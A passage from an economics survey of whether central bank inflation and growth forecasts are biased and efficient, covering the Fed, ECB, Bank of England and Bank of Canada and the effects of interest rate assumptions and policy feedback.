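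An example simpler than their model shows why the harm is greatest near the target. Suppose the target is 2% and the committee raises interest rates only if the forecast is at least 2.5%. Staff expect 2.8%, but they want to keep the public's expectations steady, so they halve the gap from the target and report 2.4%. The committee leaves rates alone, and inflation stays high for longer. If staff expected 5%, they would report 3.5% and the committee would still raise rates.

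The members could learn to correct for errors in the staff's forecasts. If they noticed that inflation usually missed the target by twice as much as staff had forecast, they could double the forecast gap and vote correctly. In Charemza and Ladley's model, members who update their beliefs from experience also reduce the damage.

The model describes what happens if somebody alters the forecast, so only the comparison of forecasts can provide evidence that anybody does. The evidence from other central banks is mixed. Binder and Sekkel note that the ECB's Governing Council neither makes its own projection nor endorses the staff's, yet the staff's projections were too low when inflation was high. Any pressure from the policymakers there must have been indirect. At the Bank of Canada, both the staff and the Governing Council make forecasts, and the Council's have been more accurate for inflation,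 though the Council sees several more weeks of information, which may outweigh some distortion.

Seong and Lee also cite a 2024 study by Argiri and colleagues, who used the inflation target and actual inflation to explain the forecasts of the ECB, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. The medium-term forecasts depended mainly on the target. This confirms that the forecasts end up near the target, but they are biased only if inflation then tends to end up elsewhere.

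### Fifteen central banks tested together

*Are central bank projections rational?* (Rülke, 2011) provides the broadest evidence for rational forecasts. It covers 2,340 projections of inflation and growth by 15 central banks, including the Federal Reserve, the ECB, the Bank of England and the central banks of Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. The projections are for the current or next calendar year, and the sample ends in December 2010.

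Rülke ran 58 Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions, one for each combination of bank, variable and year being forecast with data. They rejected rationality in 16 cases at the 10% level and in three at the 1% level. Rülke also tested whether the forecast error was related to a survey of private forecasts published about two weeks before the bank's own, and found a relationship in 22 cases at the 10% level and in 11 at the 1% level. Rülke concluded that most of the projections were unbiased and rational, that inflation projections were more biased than growth projections, and that the horizon made no difference.

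The forecasts pass most of the 58 tests, but they fail more than chance would explain. If every forecast were rational and the tests were accurate, the forecasts should fail about six tests at the 10% level, about three for each variable. The growth forecasts failed three of 29 tests, while the inflation forecasts failed 13 of 29 Mincer–Zarnowitz tests. Standard errors that are too small could add to the failures, but Rülke used the same method for both variables, so they are unlikely to explain all 13 inflation failures.

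However, inflation forecasts did no worse than growth forecasts on the test that uses private forecasts. Each variable accounts for 11 of the 22 failures on that test, going by the p-values in Rülke's tables.

Current-year projections failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test nine times and next-year projections failed it seven times. Each group mixes many horizons, because a current-year projection can be made anywhere from twelve months to one month before the year ends. In the earlier example of a forecaster who puts long-run inflation 2 points too high, forecasts would be too high by an average of 0.45 points at one to four quarters ahead and 0.98 points at five to eight quarters ahead. The bias would be larger at three years, but Rülke's data stop at two. The comparison can therefore detect only a large difference between roughly the first year and the second.

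It also has little data for each test, despite its 2,340 projections. Each regression uses about 40 projections, and several of them are for the same year. Brazil, South Africa and Switzerland each have 43 next-year inflation projections, which, at four a year, cover only about eleven outturns. If the typical error were 1 point and the eleven outturns were independent, a test at the 10% level would have an 80% chance of detecting a steady bias only if the bias were at least about 0.75 points. One regression on the Australian growth data uses only eight projections.

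How much of the variation in inflation the projections explain depends heavily on the horizon. The ECB's current-year projections explain 96% of it, and its next-year projections explain 1%. Next-year projections explain 7% or less at seven of the 14 banks that have them for inflation. Such projections can pass Rülke's tests because the estimated slopes are too imprecise to rule out a value of one.

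For next-year inflation, 12 of the 14 estimated slopes are below one. If central banks had generally forecast that inflation would return to target too fast, the slopes would tend to be above one, so the estimates don't suggest that they did. The forecasts that banks made in 2008, before inflation collapsed, probably explain part of why the slopes are low.

Rülke's sample ends before the long stretch of low inflation in the 2010s and the surge of 2021–22, so his results are not evidence against the biases that economists found in those years. He also treats each bank's sample as a single period, so opposite biases can cancel out. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two year) forecasting* (2023) found such offsetting biases at the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve. Over the whole period of inflation targeting up to 2022, both the two-year forecasts and the outcomes were close to target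 on average. But after crises the banks underestimated how strongly inflation would recover, and in more normal times they overestimated how well policy would return it to target. The working paper attributes the overestimates to too much faith in well-anchored expectations and a failure to recognise forces holding inflation down, especially in 2010–19.

### How certain the banks were about their forecasts

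Some central banks publish a fan chart, which shows a range of possible outcomes around the main forecast. A forecast can be unbiased and still have a range that is too narrow or too wide. If $\hat\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation that the bank states for its error at horizon $h$, an accurate statement of uncertainty satisfies

$$E\left[\left(\frac{e_{t|t-h}}{\hat\sigma_h}\right)^2\right] = 1.$$

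A value below one means that the bank was underconfident, and a value above one means that it was overconfident.

*Assessing the uncertainty in central banks' inflation outlooks* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2019) evaluated the stated uncertainty of the Bank of England, the Riksbank and the central banks of Brazil and Hungary. Binder and Sekkel report that the banks tended to be underconfident at short horizons, with ranges that were too wide, and overconfident at long horizons, with ranges that were too narrow. They therefore understated how quickly uncertainty grows. The study appeared before the pandemic, so the later surge in inflation did not cause this result.

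Underestimating the persistence of inflation would make the long ranges too narrow. Take the earlier forecaster who assumes that 70% of the inflation gap survives each quarter when 90% does, and suppose that this forecaster publishes a range meant to contain inflation 90% of the time:

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often inflation falls within the 90% range | 87% | 74% | 70% | 69% |

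A forecaster who thinks shocks fade quickly will soon stop widening the range around the forecast. Such forecasts are also less accurate than they could be, so more outcomes fall outside the range. The banks' overconfidence is therefore what one would expect if their forecasts returned inflation to target too fast, but also if the banks underestimated the size of future shocks.

Neither mistake explains why the ranges at short horizons were too wide. A bank would overstate its uncertainty if it set its range without fully allowing for the monthly data on the current quarter. Judgement may also play a part. From 1993 to 1996 the Bank of England based its ranges on its forecast errors over the previous ten years, but since 1997 they have reflected the Monetary Policy Committee's own assessment of the risks.

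### How common each result is

Binder and Sekkel's survey of the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada suggests that their inflation forecasts usually pass simple tests of bias over a whole sample. Early studies found no significant bias in the Fed's forecasts. A 2005 study found little bias in the Bank of England's, though its authors thought the sample too small for firm conclusions. Champagne and colleagues (2020) found no overall bias in the Bank of Canada staff's forecasts of consumer price inflation.

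Newer methods often give different results. Clements, Joutz and Stekler (2007) pooled the Fed's Greenbook forecasts across horizons and found that the forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment were biased and that revisions to the inflation forecasts were predictable. Champagne and colleagues applied Rossi and Sekhposyan's rolling test to Canadian forecasts and found only a small bias in the inflation forecasts, in the early 1990s. Canada adopted an inflation target in 1991, so one would expect a bias around then if staff needed time to learn about the new policy regime. The Canadian result also shows that a bank can go for many years without the long, opposite biases found at the Fed and the ECB.

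Results on efficiency are more mixed. At the Bank of England, they depend on the variable, the horizon and whether the sample includes 2008 and 2009. FOMC members' inflation projections generally passed one set of efficiency tests, but another study found that measures of economic policy uncertainty helped predict the members' forecast errors.

Economists have also reported asymmetric loss functions at all four banks in the survey and at the Riksbank. In Latin America and Asia, they found that central banks disliked inflation above target more than inflation below it. A bank with this preference would tend to forecast inflation too high, whatever the inflation rate. In Korea, the average forecast errors up to three quarters ahead are negative, which fits a mild version of this bias, but none is significant at the 5% level.

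Binder and Sekkel judge that central banks usually forecast inflation better than economic activity, probably because many have kept inflation close to target. Rülke found more bias in inflation forecasts than in growth forecasts, but the growth forecasts were not necessarily more accurate. Their errors were more widely spread, which makes a bias of any given size harder to detect.

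## Forecasts of output growth

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts comfortably pass a Mincer–Zarnowitz test up to a year ahead, but its forecasts of output growth fail even one quarter ahead. This is partly because statisticians revise GDP but hardly revise consumer prices. Growth is also hard to predict more than a quarter or two ahead, and several central banks have tended to overpredict it at longer horizons.

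### The Bank of England's growth forecasts

Abiry and colleagues tested the Bank's forecasts of four-quarter GDP growth for 2015–25. They left out the errors for the pandemic quarters, from the start of 2020 to early 2022, which would have far outweighed the others. With those quarters included, the typical one-year error is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in 2015–19.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
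|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz p-value: Bank | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz p-value: autoregression | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz p-value: random walk | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz p-value: COMPASS alone | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
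| Number of errors | 35 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 22 |

The average errors are small, and only the nowcast's differs significantly from zero. The average error at four quarters is so close to zero that the rejection of rationality there must come mainly from the slope. The forecasts of late 2022 probably contributed. Energy prices were near their peak, and the Bank forecast a prolonged fall in GDP that did not happen. Low forecasts followed by higher growth than predicted pull the slope below one, and a few of them can determine the result of a regression with 30 observations.

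Abiry and colleagues ran six versions of their benchmark models. Four also fail at both two and four quarters, and the other two, both versions of COMPASS, fail at one of those horizons. These failures excuse the Bank less than they might seem to, because a random walk is a poor rule for a variable that changes direction quickly and could be expected to fail.

The small averages also combine periods of opposite bias. In 2015–19 the forecasts were too high by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 points one, two and three years ahead. The Bank of England reports that since August 2021 growth has exceeded the forecasts by about half a point at each horizon. The Bank attributes most of its recent errors in forecasting the level of GDP two years ahead to the assumptions behind the forecasts. For example, energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, and the government borrowed more than its announced plans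 implied.

Earlier revisions to the Bank's growth forecasts also predicted the last revision, as they did for the Fed's Greenbook forecasts in Patton and Timmermann's joint test. In another test, revisions predicted the errors in the nowcast and the one-year forecast, but that test includes the pandemic quarters, which alone could have produced the result.

### How revisions to GDP affect the tests

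When statisticians revise growth for a quarter, they change the error in every forecast of that quarter by the same amount. If $r_t$ is the revision between the first estimate and the mature one,

$$y_t^{mature} - \hat y_{t|t-h} = (y_t^{first} - \hat y_{t|t-h}) + r_t.$$

The revision does not depend on the horizon $h$, but the rest of the error usually grows with $h$. Since August 2021, the Bank's typical nowcast error has been 0.5 points against first estimates, so a one-point revision would be twice as large. The same revision would matter much less in a two-year forecast, where typical errors have been nearly 3 points. Revisions therefore matter most at short horizons, where inflation forecasts perform best.

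The largest revisions were to growth in the year from mid-2021. They account for most of the 0.9 points that revisions added to the average error of nowcasts made since August 2021. One-year forecasts made since then cover only the second half of 2022 onwards, and revisions raised their average error less, from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Together, these averages imply that the ONS raised four-quarter growth in the year from mid-2021 by roughly 2 points. Revisions reduced the typical one-year error from 1.4 to 1.2 points, so by this measure the staff forecasts were closer to the later data than to the first estimates.

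Revisions can also change the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope:

$$\beta_h^{mature} = \beta_h^{first} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_t,\hat y_{t|t-h})}{V(\hat y_{t|t-h})}.$$

Revisions to output data that are unrelated to the forecast do not change the slope and usually just add noise, which makes a rejection less likely. A run of upward revisions raises the average error. Revisions change the slope only if they are systematically larger when forecasts are high, or when they are low. Abiry and colleagues suggest that frequent revisions may explain why so many models fail the test. This is convincing for the nowcast but less so at four quarters, where the average error is close to zero. Running the same regression on first estimates would help show whether revisions explain the failures.

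Canadian forecasts also show that data revisions matter most at short horizons. In *Evaluating the Bank of Canada Staff Economic Projections Using a New Database*, Champagne, Poulin-Bellisle and Sekkel (2018) examined 128 sets of staff projections from 1982 to 2013. They normally compared the projections with data published two quarters after the event. Using the data as they stood in 2016 instead raised the typical error in the growth nowcast by about 20–25%, but by only 8–13% at longer horizons.

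### Growth forecasts that were too high in Canada

The Canadian projections extend eight quarters ahead. The table shows average errors for quarterly growth and consumer price inflation, both at annual rates.

| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1982–2015 | 0.12 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.90 | −1.02 | −0.92 |
| Growth, 1992–2015 | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.94 | −1.27 | −1.33 | −1.14 |
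| Inflation, 1982–2015 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Over the whole period, the Bank of Canada's growth forecasts pass the test for bias up to two quarters ahead and fail it from four quarters on. Its inflation forecasts pass at every horizon.

Recessions explain some of the bias, because staff could not predict them a year ahead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth will be 2.5% and a 10% chance of a recession in which output shrinks by 1.5%. A forecaster who reports the most likely outcome will say 2.5%, but growth will average 2.1%, so the forecasts will be 0.4 percentage points too high on average. When Champagne and colleagues allowed for recessions, the bias shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

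Staff probably also expected growth to return to a rate that Canada no longer reached. An autoregression estimated on data going back to the early 1970s over-predicted growth by 0.84 points at four quarters ahead and 1.01 at eight. A forecast equal to average growth over the past four quarters, which adapts quickly to a slowdown, was too low by only 0.28 and 0.12 points. The Fed probably made a similar mistake about the long-run mean of inflation, which also hurts forecasts most at long horizons.

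Other central banks have made similar errors. Binder and Sekkel report that the ECB's long-horizon growth projections for 1999–2018 were persistently too high. Rülke's study of 15 central banks found more bias in inflation forecasts, but the projections it covered went no further than the next calendar year.

### How soon the forecasts stop being informative

Champagne and colleagues also report the typical size of the staff's errors and the standard deviation of the outcomes. These can be used to calculate the measure of information content that Conrad and colleagues used for the ECB. A value of zero means that a forecast was no more accurate than predicting the period's average.

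| | Current quarter | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1982–91 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Growth, 1992–2015 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.47 |
| Inflation, 1982–91 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Inflation, 1992–2015 | 0.91 | 0.07 | −0.24 |

In the 1980s growth could not be forecast as far ahead as inflation, mainly because it was less persistent. Suppose 40% of growth's deviation from its average carries over to the next quarter, compared with 80% of an inflation gap. The best forecast one quarter ahead then explains 16% of the variation in growth and 64% of the variation in inflation. Four quarters ahead, it explains almost none of the variation in growth but 17% of the variation in inflation.

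After Canada adopted its inflation target in 1991, the difference disappeared. Inflation no longer drifted for years at a time, so its latest rate was less useful for predicting the next one. In 1992–2015, a constant forecast of 2% was slightly more accurate than the staff's inflation forecasts at every horizon except the current quarter. One quarter ahead, the staff's growth forecasts contained more information than their inflation forecasts. This loss of predictability can be harder to see in four-quarter rates, which many central banks publish, because a forecast one quarter ahead includes quarters that are already over.

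The score of −0.47 for growth a year ahead mostly reflects the forecasts' bias. Without the average over-prediction of 1.27 points, the score would have been about −0.08, so the forecasts would have been almost as accurate as predicting average growth.

Most of what staff know about future growth comes from monthly indicators for the current quarter. The Canadian staff's growth nowcasts were much more accurate than the models', but this advantage disappeared for forecasts a quarter or two ahead. When Champagne and colleagues gave the models the staff's forecasts for the first few quarters, the models predicted later growth about as well as the staff did. Faust and Wright had found much the same for the Greenbook.

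Binder and Sekkel cite a 2010 study by Sinclair and colleagues, which found that Greenbook errors were related to recessions one quarter ahead but not in the current quarter. Fed staff could apparently recognize a recession already under way but not one about to begin.

### The Greenbook compared with average growth

Tulip (2005), in *Has Output Become More Predictable?*, compared the squared errors of the Greenbook's output forecasts with the variance of US output growth. The forecasts date from 1965 to 1999 and measure total growth over up to eight quarters, counting the current one. After 1984, the variance of four-quarter growth fell to 20% of its earlier level, but the mean squared error of the forecasts fell only to 37% of its earlier level. If the forecasts had explained half the variation in growth before 1984, they would have explained less than a tenth of it afterwards.

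From the late 1980s the squared errors were about as large as the variance of growth, and sometimes larger, particularly at longer horizons, so staff would have done as well or better by always predicting average growth. For the United States too, Tulip (2009), in *Has the Economy Become More Predictable?*, the published version, concludes that the predictable part of fluctuations in both output and inflation had virtually disappeared.

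Tulip nevertheless found no significant bias in the output forecasts at any horizon. An unbiased forecast can still be less accurate than a constant one. Suppose growth alternates between 3% and 2%, and staff forecast 2% before each strong year and 3% before each weak one. Their errors average zero, but they miss by one percentage point every year, while a constant forecast of 2.5% would miss by half a point. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is −1 in this example, so that test would detect the problem with enough data.

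Something like this happened in the 1990s. For two-year growth from 1992 to 2001, the slope was negative because staff missed first the boom and then the downturn. But ten years contain only about five non-overlapping two-year periods, so this could have been chance. Over 1980–2001, the slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.25, and the mean squared error was 7.9, compared with a variance of 9.7. The forecasts therefore explained about a fifth of the variation in two-year growth.

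Tulip also tested a rule that staff could have used at the time, which was to predict average output growth since 1947. From the early 1990s, this rule was more accurate than the Greenbook at forecasting growth two years ahead, though the Greenbook had usually been better before then.

Studies that test efficiency more directly also tend to find more problems with growth forecasts than with inflation forecasts. Binder and Sekkel report that Chang and Levinson (2020) used the forecasts that Fed staff update roughly weekly between Greenbooks and found larger inefficiencies for GDP than for inflation. Forecasts from the two weeks before a policy meeting were more efficient, perhaps because staff put more work into them. The pooled Greenbook tests by Clements, Joutz and Stekler are an exception to the general pattern, since they found bias in both growth and inflation forecasts.

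Binder and Sekkel cite Tulip and Wallace (2012), who found that the Reserve Bank of Australia's forecasts were slightly more accurate than private forecasts for inflation and slightly less accurate for growth.

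## Interest rate assumptions and forecasts that change the outcome

A two-year forecast can fail a test of rationality even if the staff who made it understand the economy perfectly. Staff have to assume a path for the central bank's own interest rate, which may not be the path they expect. Policymakers may also change the rate in response to the forecast, so the high or low inflation that staff forecast may not occur. Changes in interest rates have little effect on inflation in the first few quarters and most of their effect after a year or more. Both problems are therefore small at short horizons and larger at long ones, so forecasts can pass the test at one quarter ahead and fail it at eight.

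### Constant, market and own-rate paths

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), in *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, list the paths that central banks have assumed:

| Assumed interest rate | Central banks |
|---|---|
| Stays at its current level | ECB until early 2006; Riksbank until mid-2005; Swiss National Bank |
| Follows market expectations | ECB from mid-2006; Bank of Japan from 2006; Reserve Bank of Australia from 2009 |
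| Follows the bank's own expectations | New Zealand from 1997; Norway from 2005; Riksbank and FOMC members from 2007 |
| Separate forecasts for constant and market rates | Bank of England from 1998; Brazil from 1999 |

The Fed's staff also assumed a roughly constant interest rate for long periods. In theory, forecasts should be most accurate when they use the interest rate path the central bank itself expects. Many central banks have avoided using that path because staff may not want to predict what policymakers will decide, and because the public may mistake a published path for a promise.

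Suppose everyone expects policymakers to raise the interest rate by 1 percentage point, which will lower inflation by 0.05 points after one quarter, 0.3 after four and 0.8 after eight. Staff who assume an unchanged rate will overpredict inflation by these amounts on average. They have correctly told the committee what would happen if it kept the rate unchanged, but a standard test would show a bias that grows with the horizon.

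### A test that allows for the assumed rate

Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, devised a test that separates this effect from real inefficiency. They regress the forecast error on information the staff had, $x_t$, and on the gaps between the assumed interest rate $i^a$ and the rate the bank really expected, $i^e$:

$$e_{t+h|t} = \gamma_h' x_t + \sum_{j=0}^{h}\beta_{h,j}\,(i^a_{t+j|t} - i^e_{t+j|t}) + u_{t+h}.$$

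The sum captures the part of the forecast error that comes from assuming an unlikely interest rate path. If staff used their information efficiently, $\gamma_h$ is zero. The method requires that interest rates affect the forecast linearly and that the assumed path be reasonably close to the expected one.

Researchers can't observe the interest rates the bank expected, so Faust and Wright first used expectations from financial markets. They tested 85 Greenbook forecasts from October 1988 to the end of 1999. The table shows the results for inflation when $x_t$ contains a constant and the forecast itself, as in a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

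| Quarters ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test: p-value | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary test: share of squared error explained | 15% | 19% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| Adjusted test: p-value | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Adjusted test: extra share explained | 0% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Adjusting for the assumed interest rate changes the result for inflation only at four quarters, where the forecasts now narrowly pass. For output growth, the adjustment makes some rejections stronger. At three quarters, for example, the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.01 because the adjustment removes noise that had hidden the inefficiency.

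Faust and Wright infer from the small shares in the last row that the inefficiency may matter little in practice. But shares this small are hard to reconcile with such strong rejections. The Wald statistic for the current quarter is 16.8. With 85 forecasts, that would normally mean the variables explained about 15% of the squared error. The p-values are probably a safer guide than the shares.

The adjusted test also depends on the market and the Fed expecting the same interest rates. Faust and Wright doubted that they did, and the market's interest rate forecasts failed a rationality test at horizons of one quarter or more. In another version of the test, they replaced the expected rate with the part of the actual rate that people could have predicted when staff made the forecast. Using p-values that remain valid when such predictions are poor, they found no significant inefficiency in the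 inflation forecasts at any horizon.

That result is weak evidence of efficiency. Interest rate paths are smooth, so the gaps at neighbouring horizons are nearly the same, and the regression can hardly separate their effects. Faust and Wright (2008) warned in the published version of the article that inefficiency may go undetected for longer when banks publish forecasts based on assumed rates.

Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019), in *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts*, checked whether forecasters use their own interest rate assumptions properly. If staff raise the assumed rate but lower their inflation forecast too little, the revision to the rate should predict the inflation error. In Greenbook forecasts from 1984 to 2011, they found no regular pattern of this kind for inflation, but a small one for unemployment. When staff raised the assumed rate by a quarter of a point,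 their unemployment forecast four quarters ahead tended to be 0.02 to 0.03 points too high.

### Whether the choice of path affects accuracy

The Bank of England published two inflation forecasts, one assuming constant interest rates and the other assuming the rates markets expected, so Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld could compare the two assumptions over the same period, the 2000s. They also estimated the interest rates the Bank expected, by taking the market path and adding the change in market expectations on days when the Bank announced a decision. They used the difference between the two published forecasts to estimate how strongly the Bank thought interest rates affected inflation, and then constructed a third inflation forecast based on the Bank's expected rates. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

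| Quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate: constant | 0.51 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Interest rate: market | 0.54 | 1.46 | 2.40 |
| Interest rate: Bank's own, estimated | 0.33 | 1.37 | 2.34 |
| Inflation: constant rate | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Inflation: market rate | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Inflation: Bank's own rate, estimated | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Inflation forecasts that assumed constant interest rates and those that assumed market rates were equally accurate for practical purposes, and none of the differences was significant. In Brazil, constant rates gave slightly smaller inflation errors up to three quarters ahead, and market rates gave smaller ones after that. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld conclude that researchers can probably ignore the assumed interest rate path when they evaluate forecasts.

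That conclusion is slightly too strong. All three interest rate paths missed the deep cuts of 2008–09, and two years ahead their typical errors differ by less than 0.1 points. Switching between them would therefore have changed little, but a forecast based on the actual path could have been quite different. The estimate of the Bank's own path also includes market reactions to decisions made after the forecast. This hindsight should have given it an advantage, but it produced no better inflation forecasts.

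### When policymakers act on the forecast

Even with a better assumption about the interest rate path, policymakers still respond to forecasts and so change the outcome. Suppose the inflation target is 2%. Half the time, staff correctly forecast that inflation will be 3% in two years if the interest rate stays the same, and half the time they correctly forecast 1%. Policymakers respond to each forecast by just enough to bring inflation back to 2% on average. The forecast errors average zero, but inflation is no higher after a forecast of 3% than after a forecast of 1%. The slope in a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of inflation on the forecast is therefore zero, which makes the forecasts look worthless even though policymakers would have missed the target by a percentage point every time without them.

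If policymakers offset only a share $k$ of the gap between forecast and target, inflation will average

$$E(y_{t+h}|\hat y_{t+h|t}) = 2 + (1-k)(\hat y_{t+h|t} - 2),$$

and the slope is $1-k$. Policy can offset almost nothing within a quarter. If it offsets 20% of the gap within four quarters and 80% within eight, the slope falls from about 1 at one quarter to 0.8 at four and 0.2 at eight. Perfect forecasts of what would happen without a policy change thus pass at the short horizon and fail at the long one.

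Staff could instead include the expected response in their forecast. They would then forecast 2% every time, and a regression could not estimate a slope, because it needs forecasts that vary. Real forecasts vary only slightly around the target, so their long-horizon slopes are very imprecise.

Effective policy could also explain why the ECB's forecasts contained so little information beyond three quarters. Conrad and colleagues studied this in theoretical models where interest rates affect spending only after a delay. When households and firms in the models did not look ahead, inflation returned to target slowly and forecasts contained far more information than the ECB's. When they looked ahead, they responded at once to expected interest rates, inflation returned to target faster, and forecasts contained about as much information as the ECB's.

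Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld see evidence against this explanation in the British forecasts. If policy had removed most of the predictable movement in inflation, forecasts that assumed constant interest rates should have been clearly worse than the others, but they were not. However, the Bank's constant-rate forecasts may not have shown what unchanged rates would do. Faust and Wright note that these forecasts tended to return to target within two years, as if the committee never expected to change rates, yet it changed them often, usually several times in the same direction.

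### Why a biased forecast can be rational

In the example, staff either ignore the policy response or know exactly what it will be. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, consider staff who expect a response but are unsure how strong it will be. In their model,

$$y_{t+1} = \theta_t + a_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = x_t\,\big(y^T - E[\theta_t\,|\,f_t]\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is what inflation would average without a policy response, $y^T$ is the target and $a_t$ is the effect of policy. Only the staff know $\theta_t$. Policymakers see the staff's forecast $f_t$, infer $\theta_t$ from it and offset a share $x_t$ of the gap. Staff know the mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ of this share, but not its value. They choose the forecast that minimises the average squared error, which treats over-prediction and under-prediction equally.

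Suppose that inflation would average 4% without a policy response and the target is 2%. Policymakers offset a share of the gap that averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so inflation averages 3%. In the model's equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, staff forecast 2.8%, and policymakers correct for the shading and infer the 4% outlook. If staff instead forecast 2.89%, policymakers would infer an outlook of 4.22% and respond more strongly. Inflation would then average 2.89%, so the forecast would be unbiased. But because the size of the response is uncertain, a stronger response makes inflation more variable. Leaving aside later shocks, the mean squared error would be 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the forecast of 2.8%.

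In general, the average error is a share $\lambda$ of the gap between the outlook $\theta_t$ and the target, where

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} - \tau^2}.$$

Forecasts are therefore biased towards the target, and the bias is larger when the policy response is harder to predict. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the error is a tenth of the 2-point gap. The bias would disappear if staff knew exactly how policymakers would respond, or if policymakers did not use the forecast.

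The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is even less reliable in this model. The table keeps the outlook at 4% and the standard deviation at 0.3, and changes only the average strength of the response:

| Average share of gap offset | Average inflation | Forecast | Mincer–Zarnowitz slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.1% | 1.9% | −1.0 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.0 |

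The forecast is 0.2 points too low in every row, and staff are rational in every row.

The shading gains staff nothing, because policymakers allow for it. If staff could commit to reporting the 3% they expect, policymakers would respond just as they do now and the mean squared error would fall to 0.36. Staff who work with the same committee for years have good reason to build a reputation for reporting what they expect, so the bias may be smaller in practice than in the model.

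Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer the model as one possible explanation for the Greenbook's changing record. In ten-year windows of four-quarter-ahead forecasts, the slope was near one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, significantly negative by the mid-2000s, and close to zero in the 2010s. The slope could change in this way if the Fed began to respond more strongly or less predictably. The model fits the biases less well. It implies that staff under-predict inflation when the outlook is above target, but Fed staff over-predicted it in the 1980s and 1990s, when policymakers were still trying to bring it down.

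### Two-year forecasts in calm and crisis periods

Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England's first Monetary Policy Committee in 1997, saw its task as setting interest rates so that forecast inflation would return to target in about two years. Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan tested how closely forecasts followed this rule in *A snapshot of Central Bank (two year) forecasting*. The forecasts followed it very closely in calm periods. The Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 2.01% up to the third quarter of 2008 and 2.00% in 2011–19.

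The usual regression doesn't work when forecasts are this close to constant. For the Fed's forecasts from 2003 to 2008, it gives an intercept of 6.1 and a slope of −2.0, as if higher forecasts meant much lower inflation. Goodhart and Pradhan therefore dropped the intercept. The slope is then roughly average inflation divided by the average forecast, so it measures bias but is little help in judging whether forecasts move with inflation. Standard errors are in brackets. The average misses ignore sign and are in percentage points.

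| Forecasts made in | Calm, to 2008 | Crisis, 2008–10 | Calm, 2011–19 | Crisis, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope: Bank of England | 1.04 (0.06) | 1.61 (0.13) | 0.89 (0.09) | – |
| Slope: ECB | 1.30 (0.03) | 1.38 (0.15) | 0.79 (0.11) | – |
| Slope: Fed | 1.22 (0.23) | 1.11 (0.11) | 0.91 (0.10) | – |
| Average miss: Bank of England | 0.64 | 2.41 | 0.74 | 5.40 |
| Average miss: ECB | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 6.30 |
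| Average miss: Fed | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4.37 |

The evidence that banks overestimated their power to return inflation to target in calm periods comes mainly from the ECB. Its forecasts averaged about 1.7% before the crisis, when inflation stayed about half a point higher. They averaged about 1.6% in 2011–19, when inflation mostly stayed lower. The slopes for the other two banks are within about 1.25 standard errors of 1 in both calm periods. Successive errors were strongly correlated in most of the regressions, so these standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

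Policy feedback does not excuse the ECB's misses. If a forecast includes the expected policy response and the response works as expected, inflation should sometimes be above the forecast and sometimes below it, rather than on one side for years. The ECB had little room to cut interest rates in the 2010s, but an accurate forecast would have allowed for that limit, as Goodhart and Pradhan argue.

During the financial crisis, all three banks forecast that inflation would still be below target two years later. The Bank of England's forecast was the furthest below target. In early 2009 it forecast 0.5% for early 2011, but inflation turned out to be 3.6%. Feedback could explain part of this miss, because such a low forecast is a strong reason to loosen policy. But a response that worked as intended would have raised inflation only to the 2% target, which accounts for 1.5 of the 3.1 points. The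 other 1.6 points were an overshoot, which must have come from later shocks or from staff or policymakers misjudging the economy or the strength of policy.

The eight crisis forecasts listed for the Bank imply a slope of about 2.5 and an average miss of 2.1 points, which differ from the figures in the paper's summary. Both sets of figures show severe under-prediction. The 2020 column uses only three forecasts per bank, all made before most of the surge in energy prices.

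### Forecasts as signals

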